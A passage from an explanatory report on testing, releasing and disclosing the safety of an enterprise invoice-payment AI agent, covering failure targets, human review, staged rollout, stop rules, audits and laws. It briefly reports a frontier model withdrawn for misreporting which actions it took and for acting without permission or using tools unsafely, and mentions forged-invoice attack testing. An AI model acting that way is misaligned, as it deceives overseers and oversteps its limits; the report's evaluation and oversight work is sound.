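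Reviewers' mistakes also limit R. R is an average of the success rates on accepted and reviewed cases, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. With reviewers succeeding on 90% of cases and every agent doing worse, no policy could exceed 90%. Even at a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people.

The basic success test also counts all failures equally, as Tuan and Sanyal's pass mark does. READY addresses this with an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases. But the worst 1% of 375 cases is only about four, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that such small samples may not support a conclusion. The invoice company can use the same procedure, but it needs its own target and about 30,000 invoices to check whether the agent meets it.

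### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, since nobody reviewed the cases in the study. The paper's tables imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the cases it sent for review. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct nearly four-fifths of its wrong answers without changing any right ones.

The paper reports that reviewers must resolve 67.7% of reviewed cases for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A company can compare such figures with its own staff's performance.

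Staff may not review an agent's work well by default. Chatrath and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. They also cite research that identifies overreliance on the AI as a central problem, and Ben Green's argument that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of decision and doesn't show what share of an agent's wrong payments an accounts clerk would catch, so the company has to measure that itself.

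Suppose testing shows that the invoice agent, working alone, would send 4 payments a month to the wrong party, and the company accepts at most 2. The company decides that staff will check any invoice with a new or recently changed bank account or a supplier name that resembles another. These make up 10% of invoices and contain 3 of the 4 errors. If staff catch 90% of those 3, an average of 0.3 errors a month get through, plus the 1 in the unreviewed invoices, for a total of 1.3, which meets the target. If staff had checked a random 10% of invoices instead, about 3.6 errors a month would have remained.

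These rules use facts that software can check. The agent's confidence is less reliable for payments, because the agent may be very confident that a good forgery is real.

The policy meets the target as long as staff catch at least two-thirds of the errors in the invoices they review. The useful measure here is the share of errors caught, because only 3 of the 2,000 invoices they review each month are wrong. Someone who approved every invoice without looking would still be right 99.85% of the time, so READY's h would look excellent even though the reviews caught no errors.

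The company can estimate that share by planting false invoices in the ordinary review queue and setting the payment system to block them. If staff catch 27 of 30, the 95% lower bound on their catch rate is about 76%, which is above two-thirds. Staff should not know which invoices are planted, and the errors should be as hard to spot as real ones.

At three minutes per invoice, the reviews take 100 hours a month. The company also has to include them in the main test, where reviewing 10% of the 29,956 invoices takes about 150 hours. A system that averages 1.3 errors a month has only about a 14% chance of completing that test without an error. The company therefore needs a margin, as the clinical study did, so it has to review more invoices or improve the agent first.

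### Writing the release rule

Huo and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of ten questions for organisations. Five concern the period before release: whether the company records complete runs, knows how agents tend to fail in its field, has set acceptance criteria, has tested the whole workflow in a realistic test environment, and has arranged human oversight and rollback. For oversight, they advise sorting the agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards and those the agent makes alone.

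The checklist is a good way to find missing work, but it contains no numbers and doesn't specify who makes the decision. A company could answer yes to all five questions with an acceptance criterion of 80%. The invoice company's release rule has to specify both the numbers and who decides.

| Evidence | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices, handled by the agent and reviewers together | No wrong-party payment in 29,956 |
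| Malicious invoices | None of 299 different attacks leads to a payment |
| Software blocks | Every attempt to exceed a payment limit or edit a supplier record fails |
| Reviewers | Staff catch at least 27 of 30 planted errors |
| Stop procedure | No payment leaves the bank more than one minute after an alarm |

The finance director is a sensible person to decide on release, because the finance department answers for the losses. The engineers present the evidence but don't vote, and the internal auditor can block the release if a condition isn't met. The frontier developers also involve people outside the product team. According to the LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which covers policies from 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while at Google DeepMind, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve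 response plans.

The rule must also cover what happens if the agent misses a condition. If it makes one wrong-party payment in the 29,956 runs, the upper bound is about 1 in 6,300, so the company can't exclude a loss of about $6,300 a month. The company can repair the agent, send more invoices to reviewers, or restrict the agent to suppliers whose names nobody could confuse, but each option requires a new test.

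A director who wants to release an agent that missed its safety target should have to sign a written exception that states the possible extra loss and an expiry date. The target stays the same, so later readers can see that the agent missed it and who accepted the risk.

All this has to be written down before testing starts. If a single failure appears after eight weeks of work, the team will be tempted to exclude it because the invoice was unusual. The invoice may even have been unusual, but nobody will check the successes nearly as carefully for unusual invoices.

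### Making the case in writing

The table lists conditions but not why meeting them would make the agent safe enough. Other industries explain this in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

For the invoice agent, the top claim would be that it loses no more than $4,000 a month through payments to the wrong party. The claims below it would be that the target follows from this limit, that the test invoices resemble real ones, that the checking program detects wrong payments, and that the software blocks are effective. Each claim is linked to its evidence, so someone who disagrees can dispute a particular claim, for example by showing that the test contained too few scanned invoices.

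Research on safety cases for AI has concentrated on catastrophic harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. The first two are that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that control measures are sufficiently strong to prevent one. Both have equivalents in an office. For example, if an agent's login can't edit supplier records, the company can argue that the agent is unable to change them. Another early paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), explicitly excludes companies that build products on frontier models, so agent developers have to adapt the method themselves.

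In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents of model misbehavior. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

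In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was. The proposal concerns training, so it does not bind a company that releases an invoice agent. That company also has an easier job, since it can describe in a few pages everything its agent can do to a bank account.

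### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a thorough evaluation can miss failures that appear in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole action sequences and then restored limited access. It reports that improving on these new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, but the process is a good example for enterprises to follow, because the failures appeared while few people had access.

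The invoice company can release its agent in three stages. Each stage has its own limits, and the agent advances to the next only after meeting a numerical condition.

| Stage | Limits | Human review | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 invoices a day, up to $500 each, from suppliers the company has paid before | A person approves every payment | At most 1 wrong-party proposal in 3,000 invoices, and none approved |
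| 2 | 500 invoices a day, up to $2,000 each | A person approves the 10% selected by the oversight policy | At most 1 wrong-party payment in 10,000 invoices |
| 3 | All 1,000 invoices a day, up to $5,000 each | As in stage 2 | None; the stop rules continue to apply |

Stages 1 and 2 each take 20 working days. The company may discover a wrong payment only when a supplier complains, so it should wait 30 days after stage 2 before counting the failures.

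The conditions allow one failure so that they rarely hold back a good system. A system that sends 1.3 payments a month to the wrong party has an 86% chance of passing stage 2, while one that fails on 1 invoice in 2,000 has a 4% chance. The stages check whether the system fails much more often in real work than in the main test. Neither stage could show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by itself, but the main test has already provided that evidence.

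The company also needs rules for stopping:

- A single payment above a limit that software enforces stops the agent at once, because a block has failed.
- Two wrong-party payments in one day stop it until someone finds the cause. At the accepted rate, this would happen by chance about once a year in stage 3.
- Six wrong-party payments in a month send it back one stage. At the accepted rate, the chance of this in any month is under 2%. If the true rate rises to 1 in 2,000, the chance is 93%.

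OpenAI has published time limits for responding to safety concerns about its own models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to a November report (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

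An hour is too long for the invoice agent, which would process about 125 invoices worth around $250,000 in that time. It should pause first, and people can investigate afterwards. A false alarm would then only delay some payments.

The company can roll the agent back to an earlier prompt or model version in minutes, but this doesn't recover money already paid out. Its rollback plan therefore also has to include cancelling queued payments, withdrawing the agent's login, asking the bank to recall recent transfers and having people pay the invoices by hand. At five minutes per invoice, paying 1,000 a day takes more than ten people, so a company that has already dismissed its accounts staff will find it very hard to follow its stop rule.

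Huo and colleagues recommend monitoring a released agent through automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, regular reading of sampled runs and a way for users to report problems. They also suggest using lessons from past runs to update the agent's prompt, memory or tools. The company should hold these updates for the next planned release so that they go through its retest.

### Whether commitments hold under pressure

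A release rule is of little use if the company drops it when following it becomes expensive. Frontier AI developers have made similar promises for longer than most enterprises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Two decisions in 2026 show how differently such commitments can turn out.

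In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had or hadn't taken. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. A payment agent with either fault would be dangerous. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

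OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said cancelling the release was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. thezvi praised OpenAI for cancelling it and being open about the decision, but he expected the problem to recur and thought models were coming out too fast.

The decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because Anthropic had just released a strong competitor in Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a current flagship to sell. The decision would have been harder if the company had needed the new model to stay in business. In the quoted interview, Jain also didn't give a score that the model had failed to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand or whether managers judged the results afterwards.

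OpenAI had also accepted delays in August, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It said then that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it checked its safeguards. These delays followed the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was reacting to harm that had already happened.

OpenAI's procedures have since become more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. It acknowledges that these requirements slow down releases. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "may" review and oversee the decisions, which leaves open when they must.

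Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

There is a serious argument for such a condition. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, one of them will develop the dangerous capability anyway, perhaps with less care. But the pledge now lapses when competition is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. And because each company can cite the others as a reason to continue, a promise that depends on having a lead may never bind anyone.

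The invoice company has much less excuse for such a condition. If it delays its agent by a month, its competitors don't cause the losses it was trying to avoid, and its own staff can keep paying invoices. It can also make the rule harder to break by setting the stage limits in the payment system, so that raising them requires the logins of both the finance director and the internal auditor. A manager who wants to skip stage 2 would then have to persuade two people who aren't responsible for the launch date.

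## What developers and deployers should publish

A company buying an agent can't repeat 30,000 test runs before signing a contract, so it depends on what the seller discloses about its tests. At the end of 2025, most sellers of agents disclosed very little.

### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates found with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be significant, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that anyone could obtain and use without programming. The 30 agents include 13 enterprise platforms, 12 chat applications and 5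 browser agents.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, for a total of 1,350 entries. A second researcher checked every entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, though only four developers offered substantive comments. The researchers found nothing for 227 entries. Eight of the 45 pieces of information concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of those 240 entries were blank.

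Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies mentions only two.) The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

Enterprise platforms had the largest share of blank safety entries, 66% compared with 44% for chat applications. Their developers mostly described safety in terms of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and mentions a penetration test, but gives neither the method nor the results. Certifications like these may reassure buyers that the supplier protects their data, but they don't measure how often an agent makes errors such as paying the wrong account.

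A blank entry doesn't show that a developer skipped the tests, since some developers may show their results to customers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices, which goes further than the data support, because some may have had no evidence to withhold. The university also contrasts the missing safety evidence with "plenty of data" on what agents can do, but only 9 of the 30 agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, compared with at most 5 that had published safety results.

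The Index covers public information up to 31 December 2025, in English and Mandarin. It leaves out agents that do a single job or work inside one company, such as the invoice agent, and their developers may disclose more or less than the ones studied. The AI Agent Index website still carries the 2025 edition. Some later publications are more detailed. OpenAI gave the number of simulated tasks behind its misbehaviour counts for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI published run counts for its July and September tests. Because these come from a frontier developer and a government institute, they don't show whether enterprise platforms have improved.

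### A minimum disclosure

A useful disclosure lets a reader check the developer's conclusion and work out whether it applies elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

Suppose the invoice company begins selling its agent to other firms. The agent's first version paid the wrong party once in the main run, and the repaired version passed. The table shows what the company should disclose. Items marked "Inference" follow from the arithmetic or the incidents in earlier sections rather than from a source's recommendation.

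| Item | Entry for the invoice agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version and underlying model | Version 1.4, with the model's name and version number | Tuan and Sanyal's certificate |
| Operating limits | Pays invoices that match an open purchase order, up to $5,000 each, to accounts in the supplier record | Tuan and Sanyal |
| Failure definition | A payment to any account not in the supplier record saved before the run | Inference |
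| Target | At most 1 wrong-party payment in 10,000 invoices, set on 1 March before testing began | Koessler and colleagues, for setting limits in advance |
| Runs and failures | First version failed with 1 wrong payment; repaired version made 0 in 29,956 new invoices; upper bound 1 in 10,000 | Chatrath and colleagues, for using the bound; inference for reporting the failed attempt |
| Attack tests | 0 of 299 forged invoices led to a payment; upper bound 1%; attackers could send emails but not edit records | *AI Agent Systems*, for tying results to a threat |
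| Testing time and testers | 69 working days, including 30 of shadow running; company staff only | Staufer and colleagues record third-party testing; inference for the days |
| Safeguards switched on | Payment limits, and staff checks on 10% of invoices | Inference from AISI's tests with filters off |
| Known gaps | No test of the year-end backlog or of dishonest employees | Inference |
| Retest triggers | New model version, prompt, tool, payment limit or kind of invoice; any incident | AIUC; Brundage and colleagues |
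| Incidents | 1 wrong-party payment in the first 13,000 live invoices; $1,600 lost | Staufer and colleagues record known incidents |

The disclosure should include the failed attempt because each retest gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. If the company had failed nine times before it passed, the same "0 in 29,956" would be very weak evidence, and a reader who saw only the final result wouldn't know about the failures.

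A buyer can use the bound and the failure definition to redo the calculation for its own business. For example, a customer that handles 100,000 invoices a month and loses $4,000 on an average wrong payment could lose $40,000 a month at the upper bound of 1 in 10,000. That is ten times what the invoice company decided to tolerate. The agent may still suit that customer, but the customer can't determine that from the seller's target alone.

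The customer also needs its own test results, because the seller has never seen the customer's supplier records. The entry for safeguards is especially easy to overlook. The seller achieved its result with staff checking 10% of the invoices, so a customer that drops those checks is using an untested system.

A deployer that keeps its agent in-house has no buyers to inform, but it should tell its suppliers that an agent handles their invoices and give them a person to contact about a missing payment. A supplier's complaint may be the first sign that money went to the wrong account. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and enterprise platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer.

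### What the public, customers and auditors should see

Different readers should receive different levels of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies publish summarised or redacted audit reports and give the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. An agent developer's customers need more detail than the public but shouldn't receive other companies' records. The division below is an inference from that proposal.

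| Subject | Public | Customers | Auditors and regulators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The agent's tasks, and which limits software enforces | Exact amounts, permissions and review rules | Configuration files and access to the test system |
| Ordinary test results | Runs, failures and upper bound | Results for each kind of invoice | The test invoices and full logs |
| Attack tests | Number of attacks, successes and the attacker's access | Results for each kind of attack | The text of attacks that worked, and flaws without a fix |
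| Incidents | What happened, how much was lost and what changed | Prompt notice, with advice on what to switch off | Complete records, including names and account numbers |

The public version omits the $5,000 limit because a forger who knew it could ask for $4,900. It also omits the rule that selects invoices for human review, for the same reason. Customers need to know both, since a limit that suits one company could be far too high for another. They also need separate results for scanned and digital invoices, since their mix may differ from the seller's.

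Outsiders should receive the past invoices used as test cases only if they need them to check the results. The invoices contain suppliers' bank details, which the invoice company has no right to publish.

### What the law requires

Most recent laws on AI disclosure and auditing apply to companies that train the largest models, so these laws usually do not cover an agent that pays invoices.

| Rules | Who they cover | What they require | Do they cover the invoice agent? |
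|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | Model Report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses | Technical records, instructions for deployers, human oversight | No, but they cover an agent that screens job applicants |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework and incident reports | No |
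| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | No |

**The European Union.** A developer that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts a covered model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and gives the developer's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The Code asks signatories to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

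The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can apply to an ordinary enterprise agent, depending on its use. The listed uses include screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not paying supplier invoices. The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation and give deployers instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. If the invoice company built a second agent to rank job applicants and used it itself, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

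The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a buyer of a hiring agent may have to request in its contract what the Act will later require the provider to supply.

Older laws can still apply to the invoice agent. For example, if it emails a sole trader's bank details to the wrong person, the EU's data protection regulation may require the company to notify the authorities within 72 hours.

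California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which copies much of both. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party.

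Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and have auditors check that they follow it. According to the National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance starts in January 2027.

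These laws target catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Enterprises may still benefit indirectly. National Law Review expects the audits and incident deadlines to change supplier contracts, and a company choosing an underlying model could ask for the published audit summary. The summary would help the company assess the model developer, but it would not give a failure rate for an invoice agent.

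Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because the developers they cover operate nationwide. Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, as proposed in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors released an outline, without the full text, that would let stronger state laws survive. The bill covers only developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold.

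Colorado had come closer to regulating ordinary enterprise agents. Its 2024 law imposed duties on both developers and deployers when AI made important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing or credit. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

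### The White House accord

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also about large model developers. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring describe it as a single page with four layers of control: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of each company's board.

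Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. Kumari describes the reports as going to the board committee, so a customer would learn what the auditor found only if the company chose to publish it.

At the follow-up meeting on 3 December that set the deadline for hiring auditors, the signatories also agreed to announce, by the end of 2026, a process for controls that stop models from reaching technical systems in unexpected ways. They aimed to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, since anyone can see whether a company has announced an auditor, but the quality of the audit will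 be much harder to judge.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do audits. The question is still a good one, because if each company picks its own auditor and helps write the standard, it can choose an auditor who asks for less.

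### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean that an auditor spent a week with a product or months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer justifies.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about that system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation.

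AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would accept even less without checking it. At AAL-4, they would verify the company's claims continuously and be able to rule out significant deception.

The difference between the first two levels applies well to invoice agents, although the levels were not designed for them. In an audit like AAL-1, an outside tester might spend two weeks sending forged invoices to the agent and accept the company's word that its 29,956 test invoices were a random sample. In an audit like AAL-2, the tester would draw a new sample from the company's archive, read the logs of the failed first run and interview the staff who reviewed it. If the company had quietly removed the most confusing invoices from its test, the tester would probably miss this in the first audit but have a good chance of finding it in the second.

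TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the audits in the Illinois bill because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply doesn't address what those auditors should measure against, which was TechNet's concern. Assurance levels don't fully address it either, because they describe how thoroughly someone checked a claim. An auditor could confirm at a high level of assurance that a company met a very weak target.

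Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and these would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper proposes limits on auditors, such as disclosing financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

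### Objections to publishing

The most serious objection to publishing is that it could help attackers. If the invoice company published a successful attack before repairing the agent, fraudsters could copy it. Even general information may help them choose a target. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, but they decided publication was justified because they reported only public information about major products and disclosed no new vulnerabilities.

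The invoice company does have new information, so it needs a stricter rule. It can publish the number of attacks, the number that succeeded and what access the attacker had, but withhold the text of the attacks. If an attack still works, the company should tell customers which feature to switch off, and it can delay the public account until the repair is done. This delay needs a deadline, because otherwise a company could avoid publishing an embarrassing failure for years by describing it as "under repair".

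Secrecy also offers limited protection. An attacker can probably find the approval limit by sending a few invoices of different amounts, so the agent has to remain safe even when the attacker knows it. Hiding the limit is still worth doing because it slows an attack, but the company should run its attack tests as if the red team already knew the limit.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Prompts and fraud rules may have taken months to develop, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon. But the minimum disclosure includes neither, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the agent from a result such as "0 of 299 attacks succeeded." Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential material with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A company might show a particularly sensitive file to only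 part of the audit team, on its own premises.

A company can use redaction to hide bad results as well as secrets. It should therefore state in the published report what kind of information it has removed and who has seen the full version, and it should never redact the number of failures.

The third objection is that publication encourages companies to choose targets they know they can meet. The invoice company could set its target at 1 in 1,000, demonstrate it with only 2,995 clean runs, and advertise that its agent passed every safety test. A company that set a stricter target and narrowly missed it would look worse, even if its agent were safer.

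Publishing how the company derived its target helps customers judge it. For a customer with 20,000 invoices a month, a target of 1 in 1,000 implies 20 wrong payments, or $40,000 at $2,000 each, which the customer can see is a lot of money. Publishing the number of runs and failures helps even more, because customers can then apply their own target. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures rather than only confirm the ones a company prefers. None of this works if the company chose a convenient definition of failure, so it has to publish that definition beside the failure rate.

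A company can still lose a sale by being open about safety. Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with information on all eight safety questions, and it was also one of eight agents with a known incident or reported security concern. A buyer who compared only lists of problems might prefer an agent with no published information. Buyers can avoid this by sending every supplier the same form and treating a blank as a missing test. If three suppliers leave the number of runs blank and a fourth reports one wrong payment in 47,440 runs, the buyer can put an upper limit only on the fourth supplier's failure rate, at about 1 in 10,000.
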